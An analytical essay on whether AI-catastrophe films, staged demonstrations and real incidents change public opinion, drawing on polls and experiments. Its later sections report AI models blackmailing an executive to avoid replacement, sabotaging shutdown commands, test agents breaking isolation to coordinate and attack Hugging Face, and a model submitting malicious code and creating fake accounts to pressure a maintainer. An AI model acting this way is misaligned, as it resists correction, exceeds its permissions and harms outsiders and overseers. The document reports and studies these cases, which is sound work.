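Nobody seems to have published a survey of the film's audience. Raskin has described people crying, laughing and gasping at the Sundance festival, and Kwan says that strangers at test screenings were glad to have watched it with other people. One producer's 78-year-old father, who had never owned a laptop, could explain afterwards how the technology works. These anecdotes, which come from people promoting the film, suggest that it holds people's attention and teaches them something, but they don't show whether anyone's politics changed.

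It would now be hard to tell whether the documentary changed public opinion. By October, when Democracy Now! interviewed Roher and Harris in *The AI Doc* (2026), hacks by AI systems and other real incidents had alarmed people who follow the subject. Anyone who compared opinion before March with opinion in the autumn would have trouble separating the film's effect from that of the incidents, just as pollsters in 1979 could not separate the effect of *The China Syndrome* from that of Three Mile Island.

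### The charge of hype

Muldowney and Bender (2026) criticize the film most harshly, in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*. Emily Bender is a linguist whom Roher interviewed for the film. She and Decca Muldowney argue that people who predict AI doom and people who promise miracles are promoting the same story, that the technology is about to become immensely powerful. They say Roher seems balanced because he moves from one group to the other, but he never examines the assumption both groups share. They cite a speaker who claims, unchallenged, that AI can discover the patterns of the entire universe. They prefer *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary by Valerie Veatch that covers the industry's environmental damage, its treatment of workers, and the historical links between statistics and eugenics.

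If the critics are right, a frightening film could help the companies it warns about, since investors and generals may want a technology that sounds powerful enough to end the world. Their complaint about missing fact-checking is fair, but their description of dangerous AI as "imaginary tech" is out of date, because in July 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An attack on one company is far less serious than extinction, but it is no longer reasonable to treat all such warnings as marketing.

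### Slaughterbots and the weapons talks

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made *Slaughterbots* (2017), a film of about eight minutes, with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. In the film, a cheerful executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognizes a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Swarms of these drones then kill politicians and students, and nobody knows who sent them. Russell appears at the end to say that there is still time to prevent this.

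Campaigners showed the film in Geneva in November 2017, during United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and it drew more than two million views online within weeks. Few works in this history reached people so able to act on them. But activists had already been campaigning for a ban since 2013, and governments had scheduled the talks a year before the film appeared. The governments adopted nonbinding principles in 2019. By the end of 2025 they had not agreed on a treaty, although the UN secretary-general had asked for one by 2026. The talks run by consensus, so a few military powers can block a treaty even if a film persuades the other delegates to support one.

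Specialists also disputed the plot of *Slaughterbots*. Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, argued that governments would develop defenses against drones like those in the film and that a treaty would not stop terrorists from building them. Russell and his colleagues replied that terrorists could get them in large numbers only if governments allowed companies to mass-produce them. The film probably made the issue better known, but there is no sign that it changed any government's position.

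### AI 2027 and the vice president

*AI 2027*, a scenario published online in April 2025, had a reader in the White House. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The scenario describes, month by month, how a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own research while China tries to catch up. In one of its two endings, the companies keep racing and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the Americans slow down and keep control of their systems, though a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

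Several video versions followed, and one by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, drew millions of views. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government might pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Two months later the administration published its AI Action Plan, which was mostly about building AI faster and removing rules that hindered it.

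Vance's answer shows that a reader of *AI 2027* can conclude either that the race is too dangerous to continue or that America had better win it. Fear of a nuclear attack on Kansas did not raise this difficulty in the same way. Harris told Democracy Now! that the race will change once the competitors fear everyone losing more than they fear being beaten by a rival, but a scenario that makes both fears more vivid may not change which is stronger.

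Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that the scenario *AI 2027* could mobilize the public. They argue that most people underestimate how fast exponential growth is, so a story in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unrealistic and is easy to dismiss. They did not test this on readers.

### Artificial and two documentaries

Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial* (2026) is a drama about the rise of OpenAI, with Andrew Garfield as its chief executive, Sam Altman. *We saw 'Artificial' before everyone else* (Bogen, 2026) reports that Amazon MGM had backed the $40 million production but shelved it because of Amazon's extensive business ties with OpenAI. Netflix and several other companies did not pursue it. Neon, a smaller distributor, then bought the film, which premiered at the New York Film Festival in October 2026.

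The dispute helped make that premiere the most sought-after screening in the city that week, much as the BBC's ban renewed interest in *The War Game*. Unlike most stories about AI catastrophe, the film also gives viewers a real company to be angry with. But it is about ambition and the struggle for control of OpenAI, so an angry viewer might conclude that the wrong man is in charge rather than that the technology needs regulation. Nobody has yet measured the film's effect on audiences.

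Nick Holt's documentary *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* premiered at the Tribeca Festival in New York on 6 June 2026. It begins with Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and now says his main mission is to warn people about them. Weitzman (2026), who reviewed it for TheWrap, thought the people who had made and spread AI might be scarier than the technology. There are no published figures on the film's audience or effect.

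Netflix's documentary *AI Gone Wild*, released on 12 October 2026, reconstructs a real event, the July attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents made by OpenAI took some 17,000 actions over two days. According to *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents' Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026), the filmmakers based the agents' conversations on an independent investigation and used AI to generate their voices. They chose a range of voices to show that the agents disagreed and debated with one another.

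Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, appears in the film but has since criticized it. According to Benchmark.pl's *Szef Hugging Face krytykuje dokument Netflixa* (2026), he said that it distorted the attack and that its makers wanted to frighten people. Viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* couldn't tell where the truth ended, and dramatizing a real incident therefore doesn't remove that problem. It does mean that people argue about what happened rather than whether it could happen.

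### Forty years of killer robots

Anyone who makes a film about AI catastrophe has to compete with *The Terminator* (1984), *The Matrix* (1999) and many others. Trippenbach and colleagues think these films help by giving the public familiar pictures of machines escaping human control. But they think the films also lead people to associate the idea with heroes, killer robots and special effects, so a serious warning can sound like the plot of an action film.

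Surveys have found mixed associations between the films people have seen and their attitudes toward robots and autonomous weapons. Young and Carpenter (2018), in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. But a 2016 survey of 379 older adults, *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome*, found that those who could recall more robots from films were less anxious about robots. They also had more positive attitudes if the robots they recalled looked human or aroused sympathy.

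The two results are compatible, since a person can be comfortable with household robots and still want to ban robots that shoot people. Neither result shows that films caused the opinions. People who already like robots may watch more science fiction, and people who already worry about military technology may remember the frightening films better. Researchers also have no unexposed control group, because almost everyone has absorbed some idea of the Terminator, including people who haven't seen the film.

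These films have not stopped people from worrying about AI. In several polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, around 60 percent of respondents said they were concerned about losing control of it. But by late 2025, after four decades of films about AI catastrophe, that concern had not produced a mass movement.

### Experiments with warnings about AI

Researchers have tested written and spoken warnings more than they have tested films. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Americans for their views before and after reading a packet about AI. Of the 815 people whose answers they used, 97 read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms.

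After reading it, people viewed AI's effect on society less positively and were less confident that testing could make AI safe. The Bayes factor, which measures how many times better the data fit a change in views than no change, was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. People did not change their minds about whether AI would replace human workers, or about how much responsibility its users and developers should bear for harm. The evidence was inconclusive on whether people changed their minds about the possibility that humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to the catastrophe films.

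Some of the measured change in answers about safety testing may reflect the questions rather than the reading. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions on that subject before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. The result on the overall effect on society is more secure because they asked about it in the same words both times.

The other 718 people read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Half of the packets described AI as if it were human, for example by mentioning how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the others referred to "the mechanisms behind them". This difference in wording had little or no effect on people's views. The content of an article mattered much more than its style, although critics often worry that human-like descriptions mislead the public. *AI Gone Wild* gives AI agents human voices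 and arguments, which humanizes them much more than a few verbs do, so the result doesn't settle whether the film misled anyone.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised objections, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys before and after. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

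The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent, but the average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent or 60 to 80 percent, and the researchers used the middle of each, so the median can jump by 20 points when a few people near the middle of the group move up one range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and the other 54 did not change theirs.

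Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Similarly, in the experiments on personal stories, people who knew less about a policy changed their attitudes more. But the Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The study also had no control group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the study's authors.

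Campaigners also disagree about whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants, who read different kinds of headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

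Extinction may be the weakest theme for mobilizing people. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans various combinations of 18 short messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and those about extinction came last. The test didn't measure what people did afterwards, and a sentence about extinction can't affect people the way a two-hour story can. In focus groups, people who cared a great deal about jobs rarely connected the danger with politics and thought it was up to them to retrain.

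The researchers' data on internet searches may be more informative. Public statements by famous scientists about extinction hardly affected how often people searched for "AI regulation". Searches rose in late August 2025, apparently because of news reports about a teenager who had died by suicide following long conversations with a chatbot. Unlike the scientists' warnings, these reports concerned a real death, with a bereaved family and a company to sue.

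No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to watch a film or video about AI catastrophe and questioned them again weeks later. Hou and colleagues and Kestin and Soares took all their measurements on the day of the experiment. Neither these two teams nor anyone studying *The AI Doc*, *Slaughterbots* or *AI 2027* has published figures on whether audiences later gave money, contacted a politician or joined a group and stayed in it. The effects of climate films and stories usually faded within months, so a change measured within the hour is weak evidence of what campaigners would gain by funding such work.

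### Whether to pay for a disaster film

Advocates who want a dramatic film about AI argue that the world should not wait for a real disaster, because the first one might be too large to recover from. A film can reach people who would never read a report, and one viewer in high office may matter more than a million others. A film might also shape how people understand a later accident, as *The China Syndrome* probably did. Despite their doubts about extinction, Trippenbach and colleagues list *The Day After* and *An Inconvenient Truth* among films that mobilized the public, but the surveys of those films don't support a claim that strong.

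Skeptics reply that AI has no single worst-case scenario for a film to depict, that audiences will treat another rogue machine as science fiction like *The Terminator*, and that a frightening film could encourage governments to race to develop AI. They add that such a film could divide the public by party, as *Don't Look Up* may have done. Some would prefer stories about AI's effects on jobs and children. Others would spend the money on organizers or on publicizing real incidents, which are now frequent enough that fictional ones are unnecessary.

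Much of this disagreement is about cost. Suppose donors spend $40 million, the budget of *Artificial*, on a film that 10 million people watch. At the rates assumed earlier for a frightening film, 3,000 viewers would still be active a year later, at a cost of more than $13,000 each. Good organizing would raise the number to 24,000, at about $1,700 each before paying the organizers. If only 110,000 people watched, roughly the cinema audience of *The AI Doc*, 33 would still be active without that organizing. Ticket sales would recover some of the money, and a short online video costs far less, but the result still depends heavily on the size of the audience, which nobody can predict.

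Funders have tried to compare such projects. In *How Cost-Effective Are AI Safety YouTubers?* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen ranked video makers by minutes watched per dollar, weighted by their own judgments of the audience and the message. This is a sensible way to find who gets attention cheaply, but a donor can't learn from it whether an hour of viewing has any effect.

An experiment could test whether a film leads people to act, at least for the first few months. Researchers could randomly assign 2,000 people to watch either *The AI Doc* or an unrelated documentary, question them the same day and again three months later, and record how many had written to a representative or joined a group. At the $16.50 per participant that Hou and colleagues paid, two rounds would cost $66,000. People would want more than that to watch a 104-minute film, but even at five times the price,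 the experiment would cost less than 1 percent as much as a $40 million drama.

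## Public demonstrations of AI misuse and misbehavior

Opponents of a staged demonstration can't dismiss it as fiction, so they usually say that what it showed would not happen outside the test. Computer security researchers faced this objection long before anyone staged demonstrations of AI, and two of their best-known efforts had very different results.

### A generator and a Jeep

In March 2007 researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory launched a cyberattack on a large diesel generator and wrecked it. The Department of Homeland Security had commissioned the test, called Aurora, to find out whether hackers could physically damage the power grid. That autumn CNN obtained a classified video of the generator shaking and smoking, and reported that some experts feared coordinated attacks could do damage that would take months to repair.

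The video got the attention of Congress and the industry, but utilities were slow to act. The department had briefed them soon after the test, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, had issued an advisory. In May 2008 members of a House subcommittee accused NERC of misleading them about how many utilities had taken precautions. ASIS International's *Slow Going in Utility Cybersecurity* (2009) described continuing doubts about how well government and industry were sharing information. NERC took more than three years to require protections, according to SC Magazine's *NERC requiring power companies to mitigate Aurora flaw*.

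Control Global's *Why has Aurora become so political* explains that the weakness affected every substation and that only new hardware could fix it. Each utility therefore had to buy equipment to prevent an attack that had never happened, and there was no single manufacturer to blame. Secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to press for a fix. Waltman's *Aurora* recounts that in 2014 the department released 840 pages about the test, apparently by mistake, to someone who had asked about a different operation with the same name.

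The Jeep demonstration got results within days. In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a *Wired* reporter was driving it on a highway near St. Louis. They turned on the wipers and then cut the power to the wheels. Two years earlier they had hacked a Toyota and a Ford with a laptop plugged into the car, and the manufacturers had played down the danger because the attacker had to be inside, an objection that did not apply to the Jeep.

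*Wired* published its article on 21 July. Fiat Chrysler replied that nobody had illegally hacked one of its vehicles in the real world, and offered owners a software update, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*. The company began recalling about 1.4 million vehicles on 23 July, the date given in the federal record *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*. *Jeep Hack* (Matthews, 2015) cites a report that it did so under government pressure. In September the company recalled another 7,810 vehicles and said it knew of no injuries from hacking (Fortune, 2015).

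Miller and Valasek had named a product that one company was responsible for, and that company already had a fix. The federal road safety agency could order a recall, and it was about to penalize Fiat Chrysler for mishandling earlier ones. The Aurora test had none of these advantages. But even the Jeep demonstration did not lead to a new law. Two senators introduced a car cybersecurity bill the day the article appeared, but Congress never passed it.

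### Toxic molecules and cloned voices

The best-known early demonstration of AI misuse came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) reported that a model the company used to look for medicines had proposed 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in less than six hours. They included the nerve agent VX and new compounds that the model predicted would be more toxic. The researchers prepared the exercise for a Swiss arms control conference and made none of the molecules.

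News organizations around the world reported the number, and a 2023 Netflix documentary retold the story. It is hard to trace any law to the demonstration. President Biden's order on AI in October 2023 told agencies to study whether AI could help people make chemical weapons, but by then officials had heard that warning from many other people. The problem it showed also had no obvious remedy, because the company's software had no defect to repair and many other laboratories had similar tools. Skeptics could add that known nerve agents are already deadly and that making them is much harder than designing them.

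Legislators have also staged demonstrations. In May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI by playing a recording of an AI clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. The demonstration got wide coverage. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the senators that the government should license the most powerful models, but Congress did not create a licensing system.

A deception aimed at real voters had faster results. On 21 January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of people received a call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing law prohibited AI-generated voices in unsolicited robocalls. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, said he meant to warn the country about the danger of AI and boasted of how much regulatory action he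 had bought for $500. The commission fined him $6 million, and a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. If his account is true, the call was the most productive demonstration of AI misuse so far, but it worked because it deceived people who had not agreed to take part.

Victims also helped pass the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them campaigned for it. The act also let Congress help them without deciding how to regulate AI in general.

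### Blackmail in an invented company

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one of the best-known demonstrations of AI misbehavior, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright et al. 2025). The researchers had AI models handle email at a fictional company. From the messages, a model could learn that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of trials. Most of the 16 models tested, which came from several companies, resorted to blackmail at least sometimes.

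The story reached a very large audience, partly through people with no connection to Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a video about the experiment by Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety. The video flopped at first, then drew 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". He based the change on a detail deep in the paper, almost certainly a second scenario in which a model could cancel an emergency call and leave the executive to die. Anthropic had described that scenario as extremely contrived, so the title of the most popular version advertised the least realistic part of the demonstration.

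Anthropic released the code so that others could repeat the experiment. The experiment had little political effect. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, mentioned the blackmail that month at a House committee hearing on competition with China, but Congress passed no law in response. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires developers to report certain safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls. However, the law exempts deception in tests designed to elicit it.

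### Palisade and the turn to video

Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and later founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that demonstrates dangerous AI behavior to policymakers and the public. In May 2025 Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown command in 7 of 100 trials, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The result spread quickly online, and Elon Musk replied "Concerning". It does not appear to have led to a recall, a dedicated hearing or a law.

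Ladish has since decided that there is plenty of this kind of research and that the field needs people to explain it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he appeared in a widely viewed video with Senator Bernie Sanders and prominently in the trailer for *The AI Doc*, which had 5.8 million views. He also spoke to a group of online video makers in Berkeley who were finishing an eight-week fellowship. In return for support, they had to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society.

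Paying established creators is an efficient way to reach people. All the videos on the British campaign group ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 got just over 8,000 views in total, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute, which made *Slaughterbots*, has funded 30 media projects. View counts measure attention, and neither group has published comparable figures on how many viewers wrote to a politician or joined an organization.

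Publicity has also given opponents something to attack. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of the technology. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, industry figures blamed inflammatory warnings. A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had mentioned the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One attack is weak evidence of how millions of viewers respond, but campaigners who measure success by how many people they frighten would not notice if a few of them turned violent.

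### Contrived tests and good publicity

Critics of these demonstrations argue that researchers write a story in which misbehavior is the obvious next step and then report that the model misbehaved. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, compare such research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Those scientists, who wanted to find language, read too much into striking anecdotes. The paper argues that studies of scheming by AI models often lack proper control conditions and describe the results as if models had human motives.

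The Palisade test shows how much a result can depend on the setup. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated it with instructions that made clear the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, and the sabotage disappeared. They concluded that it had come from confusion over conflicting instructions rather than a drive for self-preservation. In further tests, Palisade found that clearer instructions greatly reduced the sabotage but did not eliminate it in every model.

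Anthropic's researchers conceded much of the criticism in advance. They had deliberately left the models few other options, and they knew of no such blackmail in ordinary use. They argued that engineers learn how a product fails by subjecting it to unusual stress before customers do. They also checked whether Claude was only playing along with an obvious test. Claude blackmailed the executive in about 55 percent of the trials where its output described the situation as real, and in about 7 percent of those where its output described it as a test. If Claude had only been acting out a story, one would expect the opposite pattern, though what a model writes about its beliefs may not be reliable.

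It is harder to tell whether such tests are marketing, because accurate results can also be good publicity. A frightening result makes a model sound powerful, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI accuse safety advocates of promoting rules that would favor Anthropic. But telling customers that an email assistant might blackmail them would probably not help sell it. Anthropic also tested competitors' models, and anyone with access to those models could check the results.

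### The tests of July 2026

Much of this argument changed in July 2026, when AI agents attacked real targets, including Hugging Face, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the evaluation would score them.

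Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI admitted its role five days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world". The company had isolated the model mainly responsible, delayed training runs and tightened its controls. No staged demonstration of AI is known to have caused changes this large. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

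A second test went wrong that month at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to its report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute said no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person.

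These incidents largely answer the objection that AI agents behave harmfully only in stories that researchers write for them, because nobody had planned for the agents to attack outsiders. They don't show that a model would blackmail someone. Nor do they show that ordinary customers face the same danger, since both organizations had turned off or reduced the usual safeguards. By Birkland's definition, which covers events that reveal the possibility of future harm, the break-in at Hugging Face is a potential focusing event, unlike Anthropic's invented company.

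People drew different lessons from the Hugging Face attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, emphasized that defenders lacked access to good models. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face first tried to use an American model against the intruders, but the model's safeguards interfered, so it switched to one from the Chinese company Z.ai. Some readers might therefore want stricter safeguards on AI, while others might want fewer restrictions for people under attack. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

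The investigation was also weaker than the presidential commission's after Three Mile Island. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI at the company's invitation, and OpenAI had the right to remove confidential information from their report. The researchers stood by their conclusions but acknowledged they worried that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from letting investigators in. METR has since called for more thorough independent investigations of such incidents, according to The Decoder.

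### Courts, regulators and protesters

The break-in gave officials a company to pursue. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. Unlike a film or a voluntary investigation, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

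The Commission could act because an existing European Union law has allowed it, since August 2026, to evaluate general-purpose AI models and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and so doesn't cover companies' internal testing. As with the Jeep recall, officials using existing powers moved much faster than legislators could have passed new laws, though a suit and a planned investigation are only the start of a response.

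Protest is harder to track because there seems to be no published series of turnout or membership figures from before and after July 2026, comparable to CND's records for the 1980s. Groups opposed to the AI race were small before 2026. About 60 people attended a demonstration by the campaign group PauseAI outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. It is unclear whether the incidents led many more people to join such groups.

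### Polls before and after

Americans were becoming more negative about AI well before 2026. YouGov (2025) found that the share who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025. Over the last three months of that period, the share concerned that AI would end the human race rose from 37 to 43 percent.

The June survey is weak evidence that Anthropic's blackmail experiment raised concern, even though it began a week after the experiment was published. Each poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin on the difference between two such polls is nearly 6, and the broader trend had begun months earlier. The 43 percent figure was not a record either. On the same question, YouGov (2023) found 46 percent concerned in April 2023, and a YouGov poll that November found 43 percent.

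The film *The AI Doc* opened on 27 March 2026. Two months later, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named it as one of their two top issues. If one American in 3,000 saw the film in a cinema, a national poll of this size would include about one of them, too few to detect the film's effect on its cinema audience.

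Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tracks how many people choose AI as one of the five issues that the president and Congress should concentrate on. That share tripled between December 2025 and October 2026, a larger gain than for any other issue. AI still came far behind the cost of living, which 61 percent chose.

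Other polls showed smaller changes. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found in September that 53 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from the share in Quinnipiac's previous poll, published three days after the film opened. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a seven-point rise in that fear over a year.

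| Question | Before the March film | After the July incidents |
|---|---|---|
| AI among the top five priorities (Navigator Research) | 7 percent (December 2025) | 11 percent (August), 16 percent (September), 21 percent (October) |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 60 percent (December 2025) | 66 percent (October) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | About the same as in September (March 2026) | 53 percent (September) |
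| Workers who fear that technology will make their jobs obsolete (Saad) | 20 percent (2025) | 27 percent (2026) |

The film had no visible effect on these figures, but the incidents may have had a delayed one. In August, after OpenAI had admitted its role, only 11 percent chose AI as a priority, four points more than eight months earlier. The share then rose ten points in two months.

Several things happened during those two months. OpenAI and METR published their reports on 26 August. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of some AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while Trump objected that China would gain an advantage. Candidates in the midterm elections were also arguing about data centers, an issue that has more to do with electricity bills than with rogue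 agents. The break-in probably contributed to the rise by giving executives and politicians something to talk about, but its effect can't be separated from that of the other events using the polls alone.

The incidents affected what people thought was urgent more than what they wanted done. Most already wanted more regulation in December 2025, just as most Americans already supported a nuclear freeze before *The Day After*. By September 2026, 86 percent in the Quinnipiac University Poll supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if the standards slowed development. Even after a summer of news about AI agents acting on their own, 52 percent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, while 33 percent were more worried about such agents.

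Concern has also become more partisan. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives worried that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The division is narrower on some policies. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). That agreement may not last when they have to choose between particular bills, especially if one party comes to see the issue as the other's cause.

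### Repeated alarms without victims

People who have heard many warnings and seen no disaster may stop listening. In experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told participants to expect an electric shock and then canceled it. When he threatened them again, their bodies reacted less strongly.

Evidence from real emergencies is mixed on how much false alarms weaken later warnings. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) found that an earlier false alarm had little influence on evacuation decisions among coastal residents of the Carolinas who had faced two hurricanes in one summer. But *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that expected deaths from an American tornado were 12 to 29 percent higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. Residents can watch a hurricane on television for days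 and judge it for themselves, whereas people under a tornado warning have minutes and must rely more on whoever issued it. Warnings about AI are more like tornado warnings in this respect, because few people can judge a laboratory's claims.

An incident such as the one at Hugging Face resembles a near miss more than a false alarm, since demonstrations don't come with a prediction that a disaster will follow by a certain date. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people become less likely to protect themselves, for example by buying flood insurance, if they think of a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more likely to if they see it as one that almost happened.

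The share of Americans calling AI a priority rose every time Navigator asked in 2026, so the polls show no sign yet that people are tired of hearing about it. But three readings over three months are too few to rule out fatigue later, and the summer's warnings came with new events rather than repeats of old ones. A fourth or fifth break-in that harmed nobody might persuade people that the danger is manageable.

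OpenAI's statement can support either view of the July attack. The company called the attack a warning shot but also said it had not affected customers' data or the operation of OpenAI's products. The company's timeline is less reassuring, because the alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came on 19 July, eight days after the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers.
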